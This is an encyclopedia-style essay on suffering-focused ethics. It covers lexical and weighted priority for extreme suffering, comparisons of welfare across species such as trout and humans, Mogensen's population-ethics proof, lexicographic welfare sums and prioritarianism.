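# Priority for Extreme Suffering When Welfare Cannot Be Precisely Compared Across Minds

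## The rule and the problem it is meant to solve

Priority for extreme suffering is a family of moral views that put preventing the worst suffering before removing lesser harms, before promoting happiness, or before both. Many writers who defend such views today use the label "suffering-focused ethics", which Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, treats as an umbrella term for any view that gives special priority to reducing suffering. These views are of interest partly because many choices affect several kinds of mind, and nobody can say precisely how a moderate benefit to a person compares with a moderate benefit to a fish or a bee. A rule that starts with the worst suffering, wherever it occurs, might require fewer of those comparisons.

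### A choice without an exchange rate

Suppose a foundation has money for one of two programmes. It can give 2,000 people with moderate back pain a year of relief. Or it can buy equipment that stuns 20,000 farmed trout before slaughter. Without the equipment the trout suffocate in air for several minutes, which may be agony for them or may be something much duller. (The case and its figures are hypothetical.)

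Each person's year of relief counts as one human unit, and each trout's escape from suffocation counts as one unit on a separate trout scale. The foundation is then comparing 2,000 human units with 20,000 trout units, and the trout total is larger if one trout unit is worth more than a tenth of a human unit. The exchange rate is the number of human units that equal one trout unit. An adviser who thinks that small brains produce faint feelings might put it at one thousandth, so that all the trout together amount to 20 human units. Another adviser might reason that a few minutes of agony are worse than a year with a sore back, for any creature capable of agony, and put the rate at five, which brings the trout total to 100,000 human units.

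It is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. A person can rate her pain from 0 to 10, but her 10 is the worst pain she can imagine, and a trout gives no rating. Experiments can show how much food a trout will give up to escape something unpleasant, but this only yields ratios within the trout's own welfare. If a function *u* represents the trout's preferences, including its preferences among gambles, then *au* + *b* represents them equally well for any positive *a* and any *b*. The foundation needs to fix *a* relative to the human scale, and the trout's choices don't determine it. Brain size or number of neurons could stand in for the missing measurement, but using either requires an assumption about how it relates to intensity of feeling, and the advisers disagree about that assumption.

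It helps to keep three ideas apart here.

- A *level comparison* is a judgement that one subject is better or worse off than another: a dog with a crushed paw is worse off, right now, than its owner with a mild cold.
- A *unit comparison* is a judgement of how large one subject's gain or loss is relative to another's: a painkiller would do the dog twenty times as much good as a throat lozenge would do the owner.
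- Two things are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not exactly as good as each other either: a hen's morning of dust-bathing and a person's morning in a museum might be like this.

One can be sure that the dog is worse off and have no idea whether "twenty times" is right. A standard test for telling incomparability from equality is to improve one side slightly. If the hen's morning and the museum visitor's morning were exactly equal in value, a free coffee at the museum would make the visitor's morning better than the hen's. If the coffee doesn't seem to settle which is better, the mornings were probably not equal. Incomparability also differs from ignorance. There may be a true exchange rate between trout and people that nobody knows, which better science could narrow down, or there may be no such rate.

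### The rule in two steps

The proposal is to do the following, in this order:

1. Reduce severe suffering, in whatever mind it occurs.
2. Then consider moderate interests, as far as anyone can compare them.

Severe suffering, also called extreme suffering here, is suffering bad enough to fall below a *severity line*, the level below which the rule gives suffering priority. Moderate interests are all goods and harms that do not involve severe suffering.

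If suffocation is agony for a trout and the back pain is moderate, then under step one the foundation should buy the stunning equipment. It doesn't have to work out how many people's back pain equals one trout's suffocation. It still has to judge that the trout are below the line and the people are not, so the rule reduces the amount of comparison without removing it.

Suppose the farm already stuns its fish, and the foundation is choosing between relieving back pain and providing roomier tanks. Both are moderate interests, so only step two applies. Each trout's gain from a roomier tank counts as one trout unit, and suppose the advisers can agree that the exchange rate is between one thousandth of a human unit and five human units per trout unit. The gains to the 20,000 trout then total between 20 and 100,000 human units. If the alternative is a year's relief for ten people, the tanks do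 more good at every rate in the range. If it is a year's relief for 200,000 people, relieving the pain does more good at every rate. At 2,000 people, the answer depends on which rate is right, so the rule does not settle the choice. The phrase "as far as anyone can compare them" means that a rough range can settle some cases but not others.

### How strong the priority is

The rule has three versions, which differ in strength. Under strict lexical priority, severe suffering outweighs any quantity of lesser harm, and lesser harm matters only when the options are tied on severe suffering. Under weighted priority, severe suffering counts for much more than lesser harm, but a large enough quantity of lesser harm can outweigh it. This version is related to the "priority view", on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Under practical lexicality, enough lesser harm could outweigh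 severe suffering in theory, but the quantity required could never actually occur.

Even the strict form gives some value to reducing mild suffering. Vinding (2022) notes in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* that such views still tend to favour reducing it when other things are equal. In the weighted form, moderate interests do more than break ties. Enough of them can reverse the result of step one, so the foundation again has to ask how much is enough.

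Vinding says one can arrive at practical lexicality by holding that the badness of suffering rises faster than its intensity, so that the worst states are enormously worse than mild ones. How much worse they must be depends on how much mild suffering is possible. His book cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the accessible universe could sustain 10<sup>60</sup> human life-years, or about 10<sup>64</sup> hours, if computers can emulate human consciousness. Suppose that an hour of the worst agony is as bad as 10<sup>70</sup> hours of headache. Then even a headache lasting through all 10<sup>64</sup> hours would be about a million times less bad than the single hour of agony, so no possible number of headaches could outweigh it. A weight of one million would give only weighted priority, because slightly more than a million hours of headache would outweigh the agony. A country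 of a hundred million people exceeds that total on any day when one person in fifty has a headache for an hour.

Vinding also describes a weaker version, "lexicality in expectation", which holds that the expected amount of extreme suffering in the future is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse than all of it together. This claim depends on a forecast of how much extreme suffering there will be, as well as on how bad each instance is. Someone could accept it and still think that a single trout's agony is less bad than a few thousand sore backs.

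### Lesser suffering and happiness

"Extreme suffering comes first" can mean that severe suffering outranks any amount of lesser suffering, or that it outranks any amount of happiness. People often confuse these two claims, but a person can hold either without the other.

The claim about lesser suffering ranks bad things against each other. Hospital triage does the same: staff see a patient in agony before one with a sprained ankle, which does not imply that treating the first makes up for the pain of the second. The claim about happiness denies a kind of *offsetting*, which means making up for suffering with enough happiness, in the same subject or in others. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, calls these fundamentally different claims, since judging one state worse than another does not imply that anything can cancel it out.

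Schopenhauer, whom Vinding quotes, thought that no good could ever balance an evil. That leaves him free to think that a million toothaches are worse than one case of torture, so he can deny offsetting altogether and give severe suffering no special rank among sufferings. The opposite combination is also possible. Someone might rank torture above any number of toothaches and yet allow that enough bliss would make up for the torture. This position has a slightly odd consequence. If a certain amount of bliss makes up for the torture, and any number of toothaches is less bad than the torture, then the same amount of bliss should make up for any number of toothaches, however many there are. Their combined badness can keep growing but must stay under a ceiling. (This assumes that adding the same bliss to both sides doesn't change which side is worse.)

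Some positions fall in between. The psychologist Richard Ryder holds that a person's later pleasure can outweigh their own suffering, but not someone else's. The philosopher Clark Wolf holds that happiness has positive value of its own but does not cancel suffering in the way utilitarians usually assume.

The foundation's choice depends only on the claim about lesser suffering, because both programmes relieve pain. It would need the claim about happiness if the alternative to stunning the trout were a free concert for people who were already doing well. Neither claim ranks extreme suffering above other things that might matter, such as rights violations or premature death, and Vinding notes that one could give those a similarly strong priority.

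### Moments and lives

In this rule, severity is a property of a moment of experience. Vinding follows the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld in defining suffering as an overall bad feeling at a given moment. So a runner with sore legs near the end of a good race isn't suffering if her experience as a whole is agreeable.

How bad a person's life is overall is a separate question from how bad any moment in it is, and the two can rank people differently. A woman might pass a kidney stone at forty, in terrible pain, and be otherwise content until she dies at eighty. She has suffered severely but had a good life. A man who feels slightly low every day for eighty years may well have had the worse life, though he was never below the severity line. If so, a rule about lives would give him priority, while a rule about moments would give her priority during the kidney stone.

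Defenders of priority for extreme suffering have often applied it to moments of experience rather than whole lives. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, proposes to minimise the amount of "experience-moments of extreme suffering", even where the subject is in that state only briefly. Joseph Mendola, writing in 1990, went further and told us to improve the single worst-off moment of experience in the world. Focusing on moments makes comparisons across species easier, since the foundation need not decide whether a trout's short life is a good one by the standard of a human life. But an hour of agony is presumably worse than a minute of it, so a rule about moments still has to account for duration by adding the moments up somehow.

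### Whose suffering, and whether it counts the same

The words "in whatever mind" rest on *equal consideration*, the assumption that the same suffering counts the same whoever has it. The Center for Reducing Suffering states this as a value on its *About us* page and extends it to wild animals, invertebrates and "potentially sentient artificial beings".

Equal consideration does not imply that the same injury is equally bad for a trout and a person. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, lists three ways in which psychological capacities can affect how bad suffering is. Pain can keep a person from work, thought and most of what makes her life good, while a simpler creature has fewer such goods to lose. It can damage the decades that follow, as childhood abuse often does. And understanding the cause of a pain, or knowing whether it will end, can make it easier or harder to bear.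 McMahan sets all three aside as extrinsic to the badness of suffering itself. He asks whether, when two individuals suffer equally, a higher *moral status* (roughly, how much an individual matters in its own right) gives one a stronger claim to relief than the other.

Peter Singer says that "pain is pain", and David DeGrazia also doubts that intelligence could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. Shelly Kagan disagrees and treats moral status as a multiplier, so if an animal has half the status of a person, suffering of −10 in the animal makes the outcome worse by only 5. McMahan prefers to let status add to the reason for relieving suffering but never subtract from it. In his example, a being with no memory, desires or expectations suffers to the degree of −100 and a person to the degree of −90. With a multiplier of 1 for the simple being and 2 for the person, the reason to help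 the person has a strength of 180, while the reason to help the simple being has a strength of 100.

McMahan is uneasy about his own conclusion. He recalls the pain of his kidney stones, which seemed to fill his whole consciousness, and imagines a dog or a chimpanzee beside him in nearly the same state. A stranger who can help only one of them flips a coin, and the animal wins. McMahan thinks he could complain, because the stranger has some reason to favour a fellow person and because he loses more by being in pain than the animal does. He doubts that he could in good faith appeal to his higher status. He still leans towards the view that an animal's suffering matters less than the equal suffering of a person, but finds it hard to believe that it matters *much* less.

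The choice between these accounts affects the two-step rule. On McMahan's account, an animal's agony keeps its full badness and stays within step one, although a choice between a person's agony and an animal's would favour the person. On Kagan's, if the severity line were drawn after adjusting for status, an animal with half a person's status would have to suffer twice as badly as a person to fall below it. Equal consideration rules out both adjustments.

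### Where the idea came from

The modern discussion starts with two notes in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper objected to the utilitarian aim of maximising pleasure because it treats pain as a negative quantity of pleasure on one continuous scale. He denied that pleasure can make up for pain, least of all when the pain is one person's and the pleasure is someone else's. He wanted to replace the greatest happiness for the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. Ord (2013) points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper was looking for practical principles of public policy, and set this one beside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

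Popper's remarks are about suffering and happiness. In them, he does not rank severe pain above any number of slight pains or set a threshold of severity. The remarks are also about people. In the passage reproduced on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he writes that *human* suffering makes "a direct moral appeal for help".

The name "negative utilitarianism" came from a critic, R. N. Smart (1958), who objected in *Negative Utilitarianism* that the principle would oblige a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy humanity to use it. His brother J. J. C. Smart, in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), argued that charity should keep us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in that sense. Knutsson (2019) found an earlier version of the objection, which Ingemar Hedenius raised in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory. Hedenius held that goods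 cannot counterbalance *some* evils, which is closer to a severity line than anything in Popper's notes.

Later suffering-focused writers mostly took the same view as Hedenius on that point. Brian Tomasik coined the term "suffering-focused ethics", which covers negative utilitarianism and other views. According to Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics, the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

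## The case for strict priority

Defenders of strict priority hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Most people will put up with a sore throat for a good concert, but many moral theories go further and hold that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. Vinding notes that classical utilitarians have done little to justify this further claim, and finds hardly any argument for it in Bentham, Mill or Sidgwick. He also describes a crowd in the Colosseum that enjoys watching the torture of a single victim. If happiness can always offset suffering, a large enough crowd would justify the torture.

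### Mayerfeld and Wolf

Jamie Mayerfeld's book *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) defends a prima facie duty to relieve suffering, a duty that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Mayerfeld is not a utilitarian, since he denies that happiness and suffering are all that matters morally. He also thinks utilitarians are wrong to treat the two as symmetrical. Vinding (2020) quotes a 1996 article in which Mayerfeld calls this insistence on symmetry one reason many people find utilitarianism hard to take seriously. In a companion essay, Vinding lists Mayerfeld's book among the views on which the most extreme suffering matters more than anything else.

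Mayerfeld borrows an example from William James, who imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on the condition that one distant person suffers torture alone. Most readers recoil from this bargain. They may be objecting to the millions using someone as a means to their own happiness, which leaves open whether that happiness outweighs the torture. Mayerfeld says his reaction stays the same when the suffering is no longer a means to anything. Mogensen (2022) reports in *The weight of suffering* that his own reaction changes. So the example will mostly persuade people who already share Mayerfeld's reaction.

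Mayerfeld also has a more general idea about why a good life might not make up for agony. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Ajandi reads him as holding that suffering matters morally in its own right, apart from how it affects a person's overall well-being. If this is right, the woman who passes a kidney stone in an otherwise contented life has a claim to relief during that hour, and the other eighty years do not weaken it. Ajandi adds that nobody has fully developed the idea yet.

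Clark Wolf (2004) applies a similar thought to whole populations. In *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?*, he imagines six billion people who are miserable and destitute through no fault of their own. Policy A would give them good lives, while policy B would leave them as they are and create a great many blissfully happy people. If the new people are numerous and happy enough, policy B produces more happiness in total and on average, but Wolf still thinks it would be a moral mistake. Under the "Misery Principle" he proposes, the right response to misery is to improve the situation of those who are badly off, not to counterbalance it by adding happy people. He knows that this rules out most standard theories about population, including total and average utilitarianism.

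Wolf argues against "commensurabilism", the assumption that well-being and ill-being go into a single total where each can balance the other. He thinks reducing misery is obligatory unless something overrides the obligation, while making people who are already doing well happier is good but optional. He always ranks outcomes with less ill-being higher, and uses well-being only to decide between outcomes with equal ill-being.

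Suppose outcome P contains 10 units of misery and a million units of happiness, Q contains 10 units of misery and 50 of happiness, and R contains 9 units of misery and no happiness. Wolf ranks R first, then P, then Q. Someone who subtracts the misery from the happiness ranks P first and R last.

The case for ranking R first seems to depend on how severe the extra unit of misery in P is. Many people will hesitate to accept an hour of torture in exchange for a million units of happiness that go to others, but few will hesitate if the misery is a dull afternoon. Wolf's ranking treats these cases alike because it has no severity line. He accepts that an empty world would rank above any world containing even one marginally bad life, and he admits that intuitions go both ways on whether well-being can compensate for a small increase in ill-being. A defender of the two-step rule can refuse, as Wolf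 does, to let happiness offset suffering, but only when the suffering is severe.

People may also object to policy B because it abandons six billion people who could have received help, and they can object to that while thinking that happiness does offset misery. Vinding describes a case in which nobody is abandoned, because nobody exists yet. Someone can create a paradise for countless beings by imposing suffering on one of them. He suggests that declining is not clearly wrong. That seems right, but declining might be permissible even if the paradise would be better than nothing.

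### Mogensen's argument

In a 2024 paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen starts from premises that many opponents of strict priority accept and derives the conclusion that some lives are so bad that no number of good lives can make up for adding one of them.

The argument compares populations, meaning groups of people with a given level of welfare over their whole lives. It uses three structural principles.

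- *Completeness*: for any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. No two populations are incomparable.
- *Transitivity*: whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z.
- *Separability*: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.

A theory that ranks populations by their average welfare violates separability. On such a theory, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their happiness affects the average. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to a decision about having children.

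The other two premises concern lives that are not worth living. A *tortured* life is extremely bad throughout. A *barely bad* life falls just short of being worth living.

The *torture premise* holds that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives. To deny it, one would normally accept what Erik Carlson and Tim Mulgan call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Take ten billion people who live long lives of unrelieved agony. According to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, a population whose members have lives that are almost worth living would be worse still, provided it is large enough. (The name comes from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent ones.)

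Total utilitarianism implies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. If a tortured life has a value of −10,000 and a barely bad life has a value of −1, the ten billion tortured lives add up to −100 trillion, so more than 100 trillion barely bad lives would be worse. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. A few, such as Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, don't find it repugnant.

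The *outweighing premise* holds that whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough barely bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall. The rationale is that no lives are valuable enough to justify accepting unlimited numbers of people whose lives are not worth living. Mogensen expects people to be somewhat less sure of this when the bad lives are only just bad, and a critic of strict priority can reject the premise here.

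In the proof, *t* stands for one tortured life and *b* for one barely bad life, so 5*b* is a population of five barely bad lives. X is any population, and G is any group of good lives. The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ≻ means "is better than". Under the torture premise, there is a number *m* such that *nb* ≻ *mt*, however large *n* is.

The proof begins by showing that a single tortured life is also worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose that it isn't. By completeness, one tortured life is then at least as good as some number *k* of barely bad lives:

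1. *t* ≽ *kb*
2. 2*t* ≽ *kb* + *t* (by separability, adding one tortured life to both sides of line 1)
3. *kb* + *t* ≽ 2*kb* (by separability, adding *k* barely bad lives to both sides of line 1)
4. 2*t* ≽ 2*kb* (by transitivity, from lines 2 and 3)

For example, if one tortured life is at least as good as a thousand barely bad lives, then two tortured lives are at least as good as two thousand barely bad ones. Repeating the steps extends this to three tortured lives and three thousand barely bad ones, and eventually gives *mt* ≽ *mkb*. For *m* equal to ten billion, this means that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones. This contradicts the torture premise, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives. The supposition in line 1 is therefore false, so *nb* ≻ *t* for every *n*.

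The rest of the proof brings in the good lives:

5. X ≻ X + G + *nb*, for some *n* (the outweighing premise)
6. *nb* ≻ *t* (just proved)
7. X + G + *nb* ≻ X + G + *t* (by separability, adding X and G to both sides of line 6)
8. X ≻ X + G + *t* (by transitivity, from lines 5 and 7)

Line 8 holds for any group of good lives G, however large or blissful. Enough barely bad lives would spoil the addition of G, and one tortured life is worse than all of them combined, so one tortured life would spoil it too. Mogensen calls this conclusion "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism", a label he takes from Ord.

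The torture premise only ranks bad lives against each other, so on its own it is compatible with offsetting. Anyone who also accepts the outweighing premise and the structural principles must deny that tortured lives can be offset.

Mogensen says he is not claiming that we should accept the conclusion, and that he aims to explore ways of resisting it. Southan's *Summary*, a plain-language digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, reports that Mogensen finds the view counterintuitive, mainly because it appears to favour human extinction. The argument still shows what a person has to give up to maintain that extreme suffering can be offset.

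The proof also applies to whole lives, whereas the two-step rule applies to moments. The woman with the kidney stone has not had a tortured life. One could run the same proof on moments, with agony for *t* and mild discomfort for *b*. Every step would still be valid, but separability would be harder to accept. What an hour of pain contributes to a life may depend on the rest of that life, such as whether the pain was part of training for a race or came from an illness and served no purpose. By contrast, it is difficult to see how the value of one person's life could depend on strangers who lived thousands of years earlier.

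### Without completeness

Anyone who doubts that a trout's moderate welfare can be compared precisely with a person's will probably reject completeness. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity and finds separability extremely compelling, but he thinks it plausible that some populations are incomparable.

Rejecting completeness weakens the argument less than one might expect. The proof uses completeness only once, to get line 1. Completeness guarantees that if one tortured life is not worse than a thousand barely bad lives, it is at least as good as them. Without completeness, the two might be incomparable, so line 1 does not follow, and neither does the claim that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

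The torture premise itself is still available, and it already says that *nb* ≻ *mt* for every *n*. Putting *mt* where the second half of the proof had *t* gives:

- X ≻ X + G + *nb* (the outweighing premise)
- X + G + *nb* ≻ X + G + *mt* (the torture premise and separability)
- X ≻ X + G + *mt* (transitivity)

So there is some number *m* of tortured lives whose addition makes the outcome worse, whatever good lives are added with them. The original conclusion held for a single tortured life.

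In a footnote, Mogensen shows that a weaker result holds for a single tortured life even without completeness. Lines 1 to 4 derive a contradiction from *t* ≽ *kb* without assuming completeness, so one tortured life is never *at least as good as* a group of barely bad lives, however many there are, even if it isn't always worse. Now suppose that X + G + *t* were at least as good as X. By the outweighing premise, X is better than X + G + *nb* for some *n*. By transitivity, X + G + *t* would then be at least as good as X + G + *nb*, and by separability *t* would be at least as good as *nb*, which contradicts the earlier result. Therefore, no group of good lives can make the outcome with one added tortured life at least as good as the original outcome, though the two might be incomparable.

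A simple ranking satisfies transitivity, separability, the torture premise and the outweighing premise. One population is at least as good as another if it has at least ten billion fewer tortured lives, or if it has no more tortured lives and at least as much total welfare among everybody else. If neither population is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable. On this ranking, adding ten billion tortured lives and a paradise makes the outcome worse. Adding one tortured life and a paradise produces an outcome that is incomparable with the original, even if the paradise is made a million times larger.

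A person who thinks many outcomes are incomparable might also reject the torture premise without accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. She would say that some large number *m* of tortured lives (*mt*) is incomparable with *n* barely bad lives (*nb*) whenever *n* is large enough. Mogensen shows that, on this view, no group of good lives can make an outcome with *m* additional tortured lives at least as good as the outcome without them. Because *mt* is not at least as good as *nb*, the reasoning from the footnote applies again, with *m* tortured lives in place of one.

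This matters for the two-step rule because treating torture as incomparable with mild misery, or with bliss, can look like a neutral way to avoid strict priority. Someone who takes this position but accepts the outweighing premise, transitivity and separability can avoid saying that the added torture makes things worse, but she can't say that enough happiness makes up for it.

The practical force of the weaker conclusion depends on *m*. Mogensen suggests that ten billion is reasonable, since Mulgan uses that figure in stating the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. He cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>. Ten billion is only one part in 10<sup>18</sup> of that, so the threshold could easily matter for humanity's long-run future. But it is much too high to settle a foundation's decision about 20,000 trout. The footnote's result has no such threshold, but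 it rules out only the claim that the suffering is fully made up for. If the two outcomes are incomparable, the foundation might be permitted to choose either.

Mogensen also assumes that all lives have a place on one ordered scale of lifetime welfare, which is a strong assumption if some of the lives belong to trout. One could try to avoid it by letting *t* be a tortured trout life, *b* a barely bad trout life, and G any number of excellent human lives. The torture premise would then compare only trout lives, but the outweighing premise would still compare species, since it would claim that enough barely bad trout lives outweigh any number of excellent human lives. Many people who accept the outweighing premise for human lives would reject this version.

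### Adding up welfare without offsetting

Some utilitarians think that strict priority conflicts with summing welfare. If the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, they think enough positive welfare can cancel any amount of negative welfare.

Defenders of strict priority reply that this depends on what one is adding. Total utilitarianism combines five commitments: only consequences determine what is right, only welfare matters in the consequences, everyone's welfare counts equally, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it, and the best outcome has the greatest sum. None of these requires the sum to be a real number. If we also assume that it is, enough pleasant afternoons can offset any torture, because the real numbers are *Archimedean*: for any two positive quantities, enough copies of the smaller exceed the larger.

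Ordered pairs of numbers can also be added and compared, but they needn't have this property. The first number in each pair can record severe suffering as a negative quantity, and the second can record all other welfare. We add pairs by adding their first numbers together and their second numbers together. We then compare the sums by their first numbers, using the second numbers only if the first are equal. Dictionaries order words in the same way, and mathematicians call this order *lexicographic*, which gives us the term "lexical priority".

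Suppose one world contains one person who suffers severely, at (−1, 0), and a million people with happy lives, each at (0, 10). The sum is (−1, 10,000,000). Another world contains one mildly contented person, with a sum of (0, 2). The second world is better because 0 is greater than −1, and adding more happy people to the first would not change this. Everyone still counts equally, since swapping people's positions doesn't change the sums. The ordering also satisfies completeness, transitivity and separability. Mogensen discusses similar pairs, but his first number measures deep features of a life, such as autonomy and meaning.

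An economist might object that a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s implies that welfare must be measured in real numbers. They showed that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, then each outcome can be assigned a real number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, *independence* (mixing the same third possibility into two gambles does not change which is better) and *continuity*.

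Strict priority violates continuity, one of the theorem's conditions. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability, greater than 0 and less than 1, at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let A be a pleasant week, B a dull week, and C a week of agony. Most people would expect the gamble to be worth taking if the chance of agony is small enough. Under strict priority, any chance of agony makes the gamble worse than the dull week, so the theorem does not apply. Someone who thinks that many outcomes are incomparable has a second reason to set the theorem aside, because she also rejects completeness, another of its conditions.

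A person can reject continuity and still be consistent. If she refuses every gamble involving agony, she can still rank all her options in a transitive order, so no series of trades she accepts will leave her worse off by her own standards. Her refusal may still be unreasonable, especially when the chance of agony is one in a trillion.

The argument from ordered pairs removes an objection to strict priority but gives no reason to accept the view. A set of pairs with hiccups in first place would be just as consistent. Whether agony belongs in first place depends on what agony is like and how it compares with the best experiences.

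### A chooser who lives every life

Some defenders of strict priority support that further claim with a thought experiment. They describe a perfectly rational chooser who cares only about her own pleasure and suffering and knows exactly what every possible experience feels like. She will live through every life in whichever outcome she picks, so what is best for her is also what a utilitarian considers best overall. Someone offers her seventy years of the worst possible torture, followed by as much happiness as she likes, perhaps lasting until the end of the universe.

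Defenders of strict priority expect that a person offered seventy years of torture followed by happiness would refuse. They also think that if she accepted, she would call it a terrible mistake once the torture was over. If she would refuse however much happiness followed, then no amount of happiness offsets that much torture.

Defenders of strict priority also object that a theory with unlimited offsetting recommends creating torture victims who would never otherwise have existed, as long as enough happy people are created with them. This goes further than allowing suffering when the only alternative is worse suffering, which every moral theory sometimes has to do.

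The obvious objection is that the chooser might accept. She weighs pleasure and suffering exactly according to how good and bad they are, but the two sides disagree about how good and bad they are, so her description doesn't settle what she would choose. If all experiences belong on the real line, a long enough period of bliss outweighs the torture and she accepts, whereas if agony has a coordinate of its own, she declines. Readers can only consult their own reactions and guess that hers would be the same.

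Defenders answer that anyone who would refuse the offer herself, yet thinks the ideal chooser would accept it, must explain why her own refusal is a mistake. One plausible explanation is that nobody can picture ten billion years of bliss, let alone 10<sup>100</sup> years, and the refusal feels about equally firm in both cases. We therefore can't use that feeling to determine whether 10<sup>100</sup> years would be enough or whether no amount would be. A chooser who demanded 10<sup>100</sup> years would be evidence for practical lexicality rather than strict priority.

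The length of the torture also seems to matter more than it should on the strict view. If offered seventy seconds of torture followed by a billion years of bliss, many people would at least be tempted. Women who have had an agonising labour often choose to have another child (though their reasons usually go beyond their own pleasure). A defender could reply that only prolonged agony falls below the severity line. But then the rule would no longer depend only on how bad a moment is, and brief agony would lose the priority it was meant to have.

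The chooser's answer may also depend on when someone asks her. Vinding draws attention to suffering that the sufferer, while it lasts, considers unbearable and impossible to outweigh. A person in that state would surely reject the bargain, but a thousand years into the bliss she might be glad she had accepted it, whatever the defenders predict. In each case she is experiencing one half of the bargain and only remembering or imagining the other. The chooser is supposed to know both halves perfectly, so ordinary people's testimony from either side is weak evidence about what she would do.

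The thought experiment thus supports practical lexicality about as well as it supports strict priority. Even if the chooser accepts, this would not refute Wolf, because she lives every life, so the person who endures the torture also enjoys the bliss. In Wolf's example the happiness goes to other people, and he appeals to Parfit's claim that benefits to one person cannot compensate for burdens on another. He could grant that the bargain is good for her and still deny that anyone may count it as good when one person gets the torture and someone else gets the bliss.

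## The case for strong but limited priority

Strict priority requires large sacrifices when the severe suffering is brief and the lesser harms are many. Suppose a health service can either spare one patient a minute of agony or cure ten million people of moderate back pain. Under strict priority, it should spare the patient, however many people with back pain it leaves untreated. Several theories try to keep a strong preference for the worst off while avoiding results like this one.

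### The priority view

Utilitarians often help the badly off first, because a given sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. On the priority view, which Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, a benefit of the same size also matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Helping the badly off can therefore be more urgent even when they are harder to help.

*Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual mathematical form of prioritarianism. A function *g* transforms each person's welfare *w*, and the best outcome has the greatest sum of *g*(*w*). The function is increasing, so every benefit counts for something, and strictly concave, meaning that its curve flattens as welfare rises.

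The square root is one such function. Raising someone's welfare from 4 to 9 takes its square root from 2 to 3, and raising someone's welfare from 64 to 81 takes its square root from 8 to 9. Each change adds 1 to the total, so a gain of 5 for the badly off person matters as much as a gain of 17 for the well-off one. The priority is finite, because two well-off people gaining 17 each would outweigh the badly off person's gain of 5.

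Parfit explains the priority view by comparing it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, on the priority view, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because of how badly off that person is, and it would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. This makes the view easier to extend to animals than a concern for equality, since nobody has to decide whether it is unfair that a trout's life is worse than a person's.

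We can still apply the formula only if we measure trout and people on the same scale. Suppose the subject at 4 is a trout and the subject at 64 is a person, so that their gains matter equally. If we measured the trout's welfare in units half as large, it would rise from 8 to 18, and its gain would add about 1.41 and matter more than the person's. We therefore can't tell which gain matters more unless we know which unit is right.

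### Badly off subjects and bad moments

The priority view favours badly off subjects, which differs from favouring intense states. Parfit compares two programmes, one treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and the other subsidising seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. The treatment brings so little relief that everyone involved would prefer the holiday. Someone who still funds the treatment gives smaller benefits to better-off people, on the ground that relieving suffering is more urgent. Parfit doesn't find this absurd, but he sets it aside and takes the priority view to be about how well off people are, which favours funding the holidays.

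In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) compares two cases. In the first, Rich usually has a welfare level of 100 but is at 10 today because of a very bad headache, while Poor is always at 10. If a spare cinema ticket would raise either of them by 1, it seems better to give it to Poor. In the second, Rich is dying painfully and has dropped to 5. Pain relief would raise her to 25 for her last days and her lifetime level from 100 to 101. The same money could instead raise Poor's lifetime level from 30 to 31. Here Crisp thinks compassion favours Rich. He concludes that both a person's whole life and her present state matter, and that present suffering is especially salient.

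One could apply the concave function to moments instead of lives. The woman with the kidney stone would then have a strong claim while the stone was passing, despite her otherwise contented life. But the function doesn't treat severe suffering as a special case. It gives a mildly bored person priority over a cheerful one, just as it gives someone in agony priority over someone in discomfort.

### Crisp's threshold

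Crisp also objects that the priority view can abandon the worst off to benefit people who are already well off. He imagines a welfare scale from 1 to 101. Raising someone from 1 to 2 has a moral value of 100, from 2 to 3 a value of 99, and so on down to 1 for the last step. A donor can either relieve the pain of ten people at level 1, raising each to 51, or give a really good chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98, raising each to 99.

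Relieving one person's pain has a value of 100 + 99 + … + 51 = 3,775, so relieving all ten has a value of 37,750. Each chocolate has a value of 3, so 15,000 have a value of 45,000. The donor should therefore hand out chocolates. With steeper weights, it would only take more chocolates to reach this result.

Crisp thinks that giving less weight to the number of people who benefit when those people are better off doesn't help much. It could still lead us to give fine wine to ten rich people at level 80 rather than equally beneficial wine to 10,000 super-rich people at level 90. He finds this absurd, and thinks that once people are doing well enough, there is no reason to favour the worse off among them.

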